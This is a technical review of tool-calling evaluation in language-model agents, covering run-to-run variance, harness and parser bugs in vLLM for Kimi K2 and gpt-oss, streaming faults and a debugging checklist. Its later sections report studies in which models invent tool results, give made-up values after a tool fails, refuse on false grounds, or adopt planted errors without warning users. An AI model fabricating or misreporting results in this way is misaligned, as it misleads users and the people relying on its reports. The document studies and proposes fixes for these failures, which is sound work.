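A model's overall score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.1 five times on coding tasks. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, yet 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 12 succeeded every time.

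Total scores can also vary between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. A language model grades the agent on that benchmark and writes new criteria for each task in every run, so the spread includes changes in the grading as well as in the agent. Grading by a model can be more consistent than this. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had its judge grade the same records three times, the standard deviation was below one point.

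With a fixed budget, a builder has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each task. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the success probability differs between tasks. Take their example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 4.8 points. Running each task five times lowers it to 3.2 points, whereas running 500 different tasks once lowers it to 2.1. More tasks give a better estimate of the average, but only repeated runs show which tasks are unreliable.

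Repeated runs can help test reliability even without reference answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measures how similar tool sequences and arguments are across runs. It cites earlier work in which ReAct-style agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of the same question, and inconsistency predicted failure.

### Changing the descriptions and reporting the setup

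Whether a model calls a tool depends partly on the tool's description, so the test should include several wordings of the description with the same meaning, such as "Returns the forecast for a city" and "Look up the weather in a given place". If recall drops sharply with one of them, the original score depended on the original wording.

The best evidence here is indirect. When Kutschka and Geiger changed the notation of the tool definitions from JSON to TOON but kept their content, Mistral-Small-24B's score on BFCL's non-live tasks fell from 89% to 53%. Switching notation is a bigger change than paraphrasing, but the result shows how much can depend on presentation. BFCL V4 tests format sensitivity separately, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, but the overall score excludes it.

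The harness can change a score as much as the model can. For example, two gpt-oss-120b runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by more than 20 points. EvalScope's instructions for BFCL include several settings that could have a similar effect. One determines whether the model uses its built-in tool calling or reads the tool definitions in an ordinary prompt. Another restores the dots in function names after they have been replaced with underscores for models that don't accept dots.

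Anyone who publishes a score should report the exact model and provider, the chat template and parser, the tool definitions, the sampling temperature, the limits on steps and output, the retry policy and the benchmark's version. They should also give the number of tasks and runs and, if a language model did the grading, say which one.

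## Calls lost between the model and the software around it

A low tool-calling score can mean that the model makes poor calls or that the software around it loses good ones. The two can look the same from the outside, because a call the parser misses may reach the application as ordinary text or not at all.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bugs reported by users of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Each bug occurred only when the model gave a particular response and the harness handled it badly. In 49 cases, the model's output didn't match the format the parser expected. Of these, 21 caused a crash, which the user notices, and 19 produced a wrong result with no error message.

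The same kind of mistake also produced different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model gave a tool unexpected arguments, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model, and in 13 of its 29 cases the agent got stuck repeating the failed action. CrewAI usually showed the user a raw Python error. Symptoms therefore don't reliably identify the cause, so a builder has to look at the text at each stage between the model and the tool.

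### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's account of the debugging describes what happened when an engineer ran Moonshot AI's 4,000-request comparison of Kimi K2 deployments on vLLM 0.11.0:

| | Official service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ended in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

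A faster version of the official service made 1,301 valid calls, so vLLM was losing more than 80% of them. There were three causes.

The first was a missing marker. Normally, an application sends vLLM a conversation as structured messages, and vLLM applies the chat template. The engineer instead applied the template separately and sent the finished text to a simpler interface that only continues a given text. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant that the model worked and that vLLM was applying the template wrongly. The two prompts ended differently (parentheses stand for special tokens):

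```
Correct:  ...the user's message (assistant marker) assistant (middle marker)
Faulty:   ...the user's message
```

Without the last three pieces, the prompt didn't mark the start of an assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. The template adds those pieces only if the software passes the option `add_generation_prompt=True`. For security reasons, vLLM passed only the options a template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted this option through `**kwargs`, Python's catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped it without an error. Moonshot AI then declared the option by name, and the engineer proposed changing vLLM to pass standard options even if a function accepts them only through `**kwargs`.

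The second cause affected conversations that already contained tool calls. If an assistant calls a tool without saying anything, the text of its message is an empty string. vLLM converted that string into its own standard form, a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template expected a string and copied the list into the prompt literally:

```
Correct:  (assistant marker) assistant (middle marker) (section-begin marker)
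Faulty:   (assistant marker) assistant (middle marker) [{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}] (section-begin marker)
```

In the faulty prompt, the model's earlier turn seemed to begin with a fragment of Python just before the call. Moonshot AI changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

The third cause was a parser that was too strict. Kimi K2 should label a call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote only `search:2`. To get the tool's name, vLLM used code equivalent to this:

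```
function_id.split('.')[1].split(':')[0]
```

The code splits the correct identifier at the dot, takes the second piece, `search:2`, and cuts it at the colon, which leaves `search`. The short identifier has no dot, so it has no second piece. Python raised an `IndexError`, and vLLM discarded the whole call, even though the tool's name was still readable.

The model had probably copied the short form from the conversation history, where earlier calls had identifiers such as `search:0`. According to Moonshot AI, its own API had generated these identifiers. The official service renames them before the model reads them, so the problem never appeared there. Moonshot AI advises other providers to rename them too. Fixing the first two causes also made the short identifiers less frequent.

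After the fixes, the deployment's decisions about when to call a tool matched the official service's with an F1 of 83.6%. Repeated runs of the official service match one another about as closely, so this part of the problem was solved. The number of valid calls had more than quadrupled, but the share of calls that passed validation had dropped from 88% to 76%. Judged by that share alone, the fixes would have seemed to make things worse.

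Some of the remaining 318 failures were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer. For example, the model called an image generator, `img_gen`, that appeared only in the conversation history. Moonshot AI's "Enforcer" blocks such calls, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

Other deployments may have had the same gap. In Moonshot AI's November 2025 comparison, six deployments of this model, including vLLM and a similar program called SGLang, had a schema accuracy of 72–76%, while five outside providers had exactly 100%. The six similar scores suggest a shared cause, which could be a missing Enforcer, but the comparison doesn't show which safeguards each provider used.

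Serving software has since begun to close this gap. *feat* (Seven-Streams, 2026), a change that vLLM merged in May 2026, extended constrained tool calling to more models. vLLM's documentation for a newer Kimi model, *kimi k3 tool parser*, describes strict tool calling as on by default. But the protection still depends on the parser. *structural tag*, a manual page for NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software, lists Kimi K2 among the supported parsers. With an unsupported parser, Dynamo still accepts the request and tries to extract the calls without the constraint, so a developer may not notice that it is missing.

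### gpt-oss and the tools it expected

A harness can also lose calls by not offering the tools a model learned to use in training. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored about 62% on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard with an open-source harness. Mavrin found 860 calls in the public logs to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the harness had not defined.

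Whenever gpt-oss edited a file, it used this same tool name. If the model had been inventing the name, it would probably have varied. OpenAI's Codex has a tool with the same name, and Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use that tool in training. When he added Codex's version to the harness, the failure disappeared.

OpenAI had not published the full set of tools, so Mavrin inferred the others from the behaviour of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. With no tools defined, the model still sometimes tries to call one, and the names it uses most consistently probably come from its training. He worked in seven steps:

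1. He extracted 5,683 records from agent logs, each with an intention, some reasoning and the tool that followed.
2. He gave the model 651 passages of reasoning without any tool definitions. It tried to call `container.exec`, which runs commands, in 4.8% of cases, `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists folders, in 3.4%, and `repo_browser.apply_patch` in 1.2%.
3. He used 240 prompts aimed at particular tools to find out which arguments the model gave them.
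4. He defined the tools he had found and measured how much more often the model called them.
5. He asked the model 160 times to list its `repo_browser` tools and compared the answers with its actual calls.
6. He told the model to call each tool by name and recorded which arguments it used.
7. He asked it to describe each tool's arguments in words, then discarded any that it never used in a call.

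The fifth step shows why he didn't rely on the model's own account. It named more than 170 tools, most of them in fewer than 2% of its answers:

| Tool | Answers that mentioned it | Actual calls | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Made up |
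| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |

The evidence is strong for `print_tree` but much weaker for `open_file`, because there were only three calls. After Mavrin defined `print_tree` in the fourth step, the model called it for 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project, up from 29.4%. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model will call many useful tools more often once it has a definition, whether or not it trained on them. A better test would have compared `print_tree` with an equally useful tool under an unfamiliar name.

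When Mavrin put the definitions in the developer message, as OpenAI's documentation advises, the model still didn't call the tools reliably. It did when he moved the definitions to the system message.

His other change was to the format. Most serving software converts Harmony to and from general-purpose chat objects, whereas Mavrin's harness uses it directly and retries malformed calls up to ten times. With both changes, gpt-oss-20b came very close to OpenAI's published scores:

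| Test | Published | Mavrin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

These results show that the published scores are achievable, but not which change mattered more. Mavrin introduced the trained tools and the native format together. To separate their effects, he would have had to test both sets of tools in both formats. He also didn't run gpt-oss-20b in an ordinary harness, but assumed it would do no better than the larger gpt-oss-120b, which scored 26% on the leaderboard. In the runs with high reasoning effort, he retried attempts that overflowed the context window until they reached a final message. OpenAI has disclosed too little about its own harness for outsiders to tell whether it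 did the same.

Another result suggests that the native format isn't essential, and that conversion does little harm when the parser works. In Gupta and colleagues' harness, gpt-oss-20b averaged 59.84% on the same benchmark over five runs, even though vLLM converted every message to and from ordinary chat objects. The harness also didn't use all the tool names Mavrin had inferred. In its logs, the larger gpt-oss model reads files with `file_read` instead of `open_file`. The two harnesses also differ in their prompts and feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format either.

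### When a Harmony boundary collapses

The parser did not work at first, which is why gpt-oss-120b initially scored only 42% in Gupta and colleagues' harness. The problem began with a single misplaced token. In one task, the model wanted to read lines 340–380 of a file called `add.py`. Its call should have looked like the first line below, but it wrote the second:

```
Correct:  to=functions.file_read (constrain marker) json (message marker) {arguments}
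Faulty:   to=functions.file_read (channel marker) commentary code (message marker) {arguments}
```

The parser read the extra, spelled-out channel marker and the word after it, `commentary`, as part of the tool's name, `file_read`. The harness had no tool with that combined name, so it rejected the call, although the arguments were intact. In other cases, the boundaries between the parts of the call were so badly broken that the parser produced a call with no arguments.

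The error message was misleading, and the model had no way to detect that an extra token had caused the problem. It treated the error as a wrong name and tried `file_read` again, this time in the `analysis` channel, but the call never ran. It then searched the project instead of reading those lines. Gupta and colleagues attribute the second failure to the wrong channel. But the search that followed was made in the same channel and did run, so the channel can't be the whole explanation.

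A faulty call also stays in the conversation history. The misplaced marker is part of a tool's name, so whenever the server re-encodes the conversation, it encodes the marker as ordinary text and can't restore the original token. The model then bases its next steps on a false record of what it did.

Gupta and colleagues describe the fault as rare and intermittent but don't say what share of turns it affects. The one published rate is for the smaller model. eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser*, reported that about 35% of calls failed before a patch and none afterwards, without describing the test. The patch deletes the stray marker and everything after it from the tool's name. bbrowning, in *Strip duplicate channel markers from message headers*, proposed a similar repair to OpenAI's Harmony library. In the discussion of the first patch, bbrowning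 noted that the fault often appears only after ten or more turns, so a short test can easily miss it.

If each turn had an independent 1% chance of collapsing, about 63% of 100-turn tasks would contain at least one collapse. If the software retried each collapsed turn once, with the same risk, only about 1% of tasks would contain a collapse that the retry didn't fix.

Retries work well here because the fault comes from random sampling. OpenAI recommends running gpt-oss at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a small chance of a misplaced marker, but sampling again from the same prompt usually produces a normal call. Gupta and colleagues changed the server to report every such failure as an explicit error. The harness then waits briefly and resends the same prompt, so the faulty turn never enters the history. They report that this recovered from all the parsing errors. A corrected build of vLLM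 also eliminated the errors with the same agent. The paper doesn't give a separate benchmark score for each remedy.

The developers disagree about what is at fault. Gupta and colleagues blame the server's handling of Harmony, not the model. eous thought OpenAI should make the model follow its own format, and eventually abandoned the patch and fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b. Both have a point, because the model writes the extra marker and the parser turns that small error into a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

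A builder can use both repairs. Deleting the stray text saves the call without a second attempt when its arguments are intact, but only a retry can help when they are missing. The current Harmony parser in vLLM cleans up tool names. If the output ends mid-message, the parser returns whatever text it could recover and logs a warning.

### Parsers that fail only while streaming

Many applications show a response while the model is still writing it. The server sends the text in small pieces, called deltas, and the parser has to sort each one into reasoning, ordinary text or a tool call before the rest arrives. Poolside found two faults in this kind of parsing while preparing its Laguna coding models for vLLM.

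The existing parsers assumed that each delta held exactly one token. Usually it does, but speculative decoding can produce several tokens at once, and vLLM merges waiting deltas when the model writes faster than the receiving software reads. One delta may then contain the end of the reasoning and the start of whatever comes next:

| Delta | What the old parser did |
|---|---|
| The tag that ends the reasoning, alone | Switched from reasoning to ordinary text |
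| The same tag, followed by the beginning of the next part | Switched to ordinary text and dropped everything after the tag |

If the dropped text includes the opening tag of a tool call, the parser can't detect that a call began. The result looks the same as if the model had misused its special tokens, so a developer may blame the training. The fault depends on timing and server settings, so a developer who tests one request at a time on a server with little traffic may never see it.

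The second fault was in how the parser checked whether the model had finished reasoning. It searched the entire prompt for a tag that closes a block of reasoning. Laguna keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so from the second turn on, the parser could find an old closing tag and treat the new reasoning as finished before it began. Poolside's replacement searches only the current turn. Each parser had worked for the model it was written for, and the fault appeared only with a chat template that kept different content in the history.

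The parser for Kimi K2.5 had similar problems. It silently dropped any call that arrived in a single delta, and its buffer was limited to 8 kilobytes, which a call that writes a long source file could exceed. In March 2026, karanb192 (2026) submitted a rewrite to vLLM to fix the dropped calls and raise the limit to 512 kilobytes.

Developers can catch many of these faults by saving the raw output of some correct calls and running it through the parser all at once, then one token at a time, then in pieces of random size. The parser should extract the same calls every time.

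No matter how the text arrives, the parser can still misread calls in Kimi K3's format, which inserts text arguments without escaping them. vLLM's documentation warns that if an argument contains the exact text of a closing marker, the parser can't distinguish it from a real one. This could happen when a coding agent edits the parser's own source code, but it won't happen with a weather tool.

### A checklist from symptom to cause

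Diagnosing a lost call starts with one saved request that fails, including its full history and tool definitions. The steps below begin with what the model reads and end with what the tool receives. If a call passes all of them, it reached the tool as the model wrote it, and any remaining mistake is in the call's content.

1. Print the rendered prompt, especially if the model answers in plain text when it should call a tool. Check that it contains the tool definitions and ends with the marker for the assistant's turn, and look for stray code such as a literal list. Then compare it with what the model's own template produces outside the server. Check the sampling settings at the same time: Kimi traced a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong settings, and its service now requires a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode.

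2. Compare the token IDs if the text looks right but the model still behaves strangely, or if cache use suddenly drops to zero. A marker can look correct in print even though the software encoded it as several ordinary tokens.

3. Save the raw output before any parser changes it, along with the reason generation stopped. If the output contains no call, the fault lies in the prompt or the model. If it contains half a call, the model probably hit the output limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends sending the request again with more room, at most three times. If the model keeps calling the same undefined tool, it may have learned that tool in training, and the harness should offer it.

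4. Run the parser on the saved output if the call is complete there but missing from the API's response. Test it with the whole text and then with pieces of different sizes. A fault that appears only with some sizes is a streaming fault.

5. Shorten the history if the call works in a new conversation but fails in a long one. Look for identifiers in the wrong format, empty messages, faulty calls from earlier turns, and calls without results. In one Gemini-CLI bug that Chen and colleagues describe, the number of results no longer matched the number of calls. The API rejected the request and every later one in that session.

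6. Validate the parsed call against the schema if the harness rejects it. Check that the current request declares the tool and that constrained decoding is really on. If the call is valid but the tool does something unexpected, log the values that the tool actually receives. In another Gemini-CLI bug, the model wrote a valid commit message with a few words between backticks. The harness passed it through a command shell, which treated those words as a command and removed them from the message.

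## Well-formed calls that go wrong

A call can pass the parser and the schema check and still be a mistake. The software reports no error in these cases, so a builder has to compare the request, the call, the result and the answer in the log. The table lists the failures in the order in which they can occur:

| Failure | How it shows in a log |
|---|---|
| Missed call | An answer, with no opening delimiter in the raw output |
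| Needless call | A call, although the same request run without tools gives an equally good answer |
| Wrong tool | A valid call that doesn't fit the request, such as `create_event` when the user wants to move an event |
| Wrong argument | A valid call with a value that the conversation doesn't support |
| Invented result | Values in the answer, with no result span before it |
| Answer after a failed result | A result span without a usable value, then an answer that gives one |
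| Trust in a wrong result | An answer that matches the result span; only an outside check reveals the error |

### Missed calls

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how a missed call can make a task fail. A user wanted 30 gallons of fuel added to a car's tank, for a total of 40. The model skipped a call early in the conversation and later failed to add the fuel, so the tank still held 10 gallons at the end.

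Training data full of stock refusals can cause missed calls. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, found that a model can also skip a call when its hidden state clearly indicates that the request needs a tool. They gave small models requests involving code, mathematics, search and translation. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a request needed a tool from the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe ranked a request that needed a tool above one that didn't 99.96% of the time, yet the model started only 11.5% of the necessary calls.

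Such a high score may partly reflect differences in wording between the two kinds of request. Even so, the hidden state contained information that did not show in the model's behaviour.

Making every call more likely is a poor remedy, since it cost Toolformer much of its ability to tell which inputs needed one. ASA, short for Activation Steering Adapter, instead changes the hidden state in a direction that depends on the request. Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of requests that needed a tool, did the same for those that didn't, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a vector that points towards calling. They computed one such vector for all requests, $\hat v_{\text{all}}$, and one for each subject, $\hat v_d$, and scaled each to length 1. At one middle layer, before the first token of the response, the software changes the hidden state $h$ to

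$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(\hat v_d + \beta\,\hat v_{\text{all}})$$

A small classifier picks the subject $d$. The two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the change and the weight of the general vector, respectively. The gate $g$ depends on a probe's estimate of how likely the request is to need a tool. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, $g$ is +1 if the estimate is above 0.6, −1 if it is below 0.4, and 0 in between. The method can therefore encourage a call, discourage one or do nothing, without changing the model's weights.

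| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Necessary calls started | Calls started when none was needed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 14.6% | 18% |
| Examples added to the prompt | 20.8% | 27.1% | 28% |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 58.3% | 45.8% | 57% |
| ASA | 35.4% | 5.2% | 50% |
| ASA without the gate | 36.5% | 50.0% | 39% |
| ASA with a random vector | 10.4% | 8.3% | 18% |

Fine-tuning had the highest F1, but the fine-tuned model called a tool for nearly half of the requests that needed none. Most of ASA's advantage here comes from the gate.

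ASA still missed almost two thirds of the necessary calls, and the share of calls with the right tool name fell from 96% to 74%. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the share of necessary calls that the model started from 43.8% to 71.9%, but Wang and colleagues report results at the best strength for each subject, which probably inflates the improvement. The method also requires access to the hidden state, so it doesn't work through a closed API.

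### Needless calls

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite fault, calling a tool when none is needed, in 18 simulated environments. Their easy tasks include multiplying 235 by 48, and their hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented events. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

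An obvious remedy is to tell the model that tools are expensive. Sun and colleagues compared such instructions with a method of their own on six Qwen3 and Llama models. The table gives average changes from a neutral prompt, with accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
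| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −6.3 | −11.1 |
| The same, with reasoning first | −1.00 | −9.9 | −29.3 |
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The mild instruction had almost no effect, and the strong one also suppressed necessary calls. Asking the model to reason first made results worse, especially for the Llama models, which described a call and then didn't produce a valid one. With a neutral prompt, adding the reasoning step cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%.

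The method in the last row also uses a linear probe. Sun and colleagues ran each model without tools on 900 training tasks, labelled those it failed as needing a tool, and trained the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. Based on the probe's prediction, the software starts the model's response with a sentence saying either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. This removed 38% of all calls, with an average loss of 1.7 points. The Llama models sometimes ignored the sentence, but forcing the start of the required output format restored control.

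These are older open models, but newer ones have the problem too. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models, including recent commercial ones, averaged 0.93 calls on simple problems and only slightly more on complex ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers made calls more often. This finding comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't prove that the training caused the extra calls.

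A developer without access to hidden states can choose better examples for the prompt. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* that an ordinary search for similar examples might match "What kind of weather do you like?" with a request for tomorrow's forecast, though only the forecast needs a call. They trained the search to prefer similar examples that also require the same decision about whether to make a call. Averaged over 14 models, one version raised the share of correct direct answers from 48.5% to 53.8% on one benchmark. On another, it improved decisions to search by 1.4 points and decisions not to search by 2.6 points. These gains are modest, but they don't come from suppressing necessary calls.

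### Choosing among similar tools

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The `update_event` tool seems right, but it needs the event's identifier, which the assistant must first get from `search_events`. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tests whether showing a model only the tools it needs at each step reduces mistakes such as calling `update_event` too early.

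In their method, each tool has a list of the information it requires and the information it produces. The software searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads from what is already known to the user's goal, then shows the model only the first tool in that chain. In the example, it shows `search_events` first and `update_event` once the identifier is known. They compared this with other filters on 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks, using 100 tools and four models:

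| Tools the model sees | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| The five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose inputs are known | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on the chain | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

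The last row is weak evidence of the model's judgement, because the software had already made the choice. The researchers also gave the software a precise goal and accurate lists of inputs and outputs for every task, which it would rarely have in practice. Filtering raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when given all 100 tools, so filtering mainly reduced its token use.

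Keyword filtering lowered success when it hid the tool the model needed. Before using a filter, a builder should check on real requests how often it keeps the right tool. Where the order of steps is fixed, a simple rule can do some of the filtering, such as hiding `update_event` until a search has returned an identifier.

### Valid calls with wrong values

Xu and colleagues used their PluginEval benchmark to separate mistakes in choosing tools from mistakes in filling in arguments. The first four columns give shares of the requests that needed a call. The last column gives the share of requests needing no call for which the model made one anyway.

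| Model | Required tool not called | Wrong date or time | Missing argument | Other wrong value | Unwanted call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 24.2% |

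Dates and times account for about half of each model's argument errors. GPT-5.4 made the fewest argument errors, partly because it missed more calls and so supplied arguments less often. The requests were in Chinese and deliberately included many hard cases, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. A language model classified the errors, and human reviewers confirmed 88–93% of its judgments about arguments.

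The mix of errors depends on the tools. On the biomedical databases in *BioTool* (2026), GPT-5.1 added unwanted arguments in 34.9% of the tests, gave wrong values in 28.9% and left out arguments in only 5.0%. A typical wrong value is `blastp` in place of `tblastn`. Both are valid names of search programs, but `blastp` compares proteins with proteins, while `tblastn` compares proteins with translated DNA.

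*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) also reports that wrong values are the most common argument error. However, its figures come from scoring test scenarios that a language model wrote from tool descriptions, not calls that an agent made while working, so they don't measure how often agents make these errors.

A single wrong value in a tool call can make the final outcome wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven models on simulated weather, calendar and medical tasks, with and without one change to the first call. The change replaced a correct value with another valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered call ran without a schema error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In more than half of the runs that went from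 right to wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct value, although the result often named the wrong city or patient.

When three language models judged the answers, the measured increase was only 2.5 points overall. The judges compared each answer with a description of the task, which couldn't show whether the temperature was for the right city. Comparing the logged arguments with the request shows whether the model looked up the right city.

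Training can reduce these errors. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) found that models made more mistakes with values from the user's request than with values from earlier calls. Reinforcement learning reduced both kinds of mistake, while supervised training made wrong tool choices more common. Two measures that need no training also seem sensible, though these studies did not test them: software could convert phrases such as "next Friday" into dates, and an assistant could read the values back to the user before an irreversible action.

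### Results the model writes itself

A model can write a call and then make up the result before any tool runs. Gurram tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, and measured how often a run ended in an answer that reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and was 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are minimum figures because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

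The harness contributed to these failures. It used ReAct-style text without a stop string, so a model could write an action and a final answer in the same output. The parser then accepted the answer and ignored the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model's call was never executed.

The usual stop string should prevent this, and the harness can also reject a final answer while a call is pending. Gurram didn't test either change alone. But Qwen2.5-14B made real calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with built-in function calling, which suggests that the interface strongly affects whether a model makes real calls.

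Some models invent results without writing a call. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required Gemini 3 Flash to run a verification tool before continuing, but it made no calls and invented the results. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose cloud failures, suggests searching logs for phrases such as "I'll assume" or "simulate the response" with no matching tool message. A more general check is to require a tool message before any answer that depends on a tool's result.

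Checking the answer's text is less reliable. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in none of the tool results. On GPT-4o-mini's tasks, the monitor withheld 186 answers, of which 100 were wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. The monitor did worse partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for unsupported values.

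### Answers after a failed result

In the next failure, the tool runs but returns nothing usable, and the model gives an answer anyway. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated this step with 1,024 questions about fictional bank accounts, stock levels, flights and similar records. The software forced a call, and every attempt returned the same unusable result, so the model could not find the answer and the only correct response was to report the failure.

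The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. A language model judged the responses. It counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it refused for a false reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Almost all of these gave a value, and the rate depended on how the tool failed:

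| What the tool returned | Status reported to the model | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Data without the required field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Unreadable text such as `#Zx!!` | OK | 23.3% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

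The model reported the failure every time the result indicated that the call had failed, but it often didn't recognize that a value was unusable when the status was "OK".

The total may overstate the danger to users. The judge also counted a response as dishonest if it repeated the unusable text, for example by giving an account balance as `#Zx!!`. Most users would notice that, but they would have no reason to doubt an invented balance of $4,182.30.

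The best remedy was a short instruction telling the model to write a line, before answering, stating whether retrieval was OK or had failed. This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, cut them only to 6.5%. The instruction also worked when Sethi and colleagues added it to the prompts of three agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

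Software can read the status line too. At least 99.7% of the responses that declared a failure were honest reports, while nearly half of those that left out the line gave an unsupported value. But every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable one. A builder should test that before using the instruction.

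The harness can also make silent failures explicit by checking for empty fields, placeholders and old timestamps, and returning an error status when it finds them. Sethi and colleagues leave this for future work, but the zeros in the table are a strong reason to try it.

### Trusting a wrong result

A tool can also return a believable but wrong value. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a result that matched a plausible amount to the wrong store, although the source table had the correct pair. Nothing in the call or its status would reveal the error.

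Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted such errors in the results of three tools and tested 14 models. The last column covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool:

| Tool | Example of a planted error | Error adopted | Error adopted despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A former German chancellor named as the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
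| Another model that summarises documents | A paper's method replaced with a different one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | Every number scaled up or down, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted about half of the errors.

A model is often right to trust a search result over its memory, especially for facts that change. Trusting a code tool's result is harder to justify when the model can do the arithmetic itself. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning included a mention of a conflict at least 88% of the time and the correct value about two thirds of the time or more. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error included a warning to the user.

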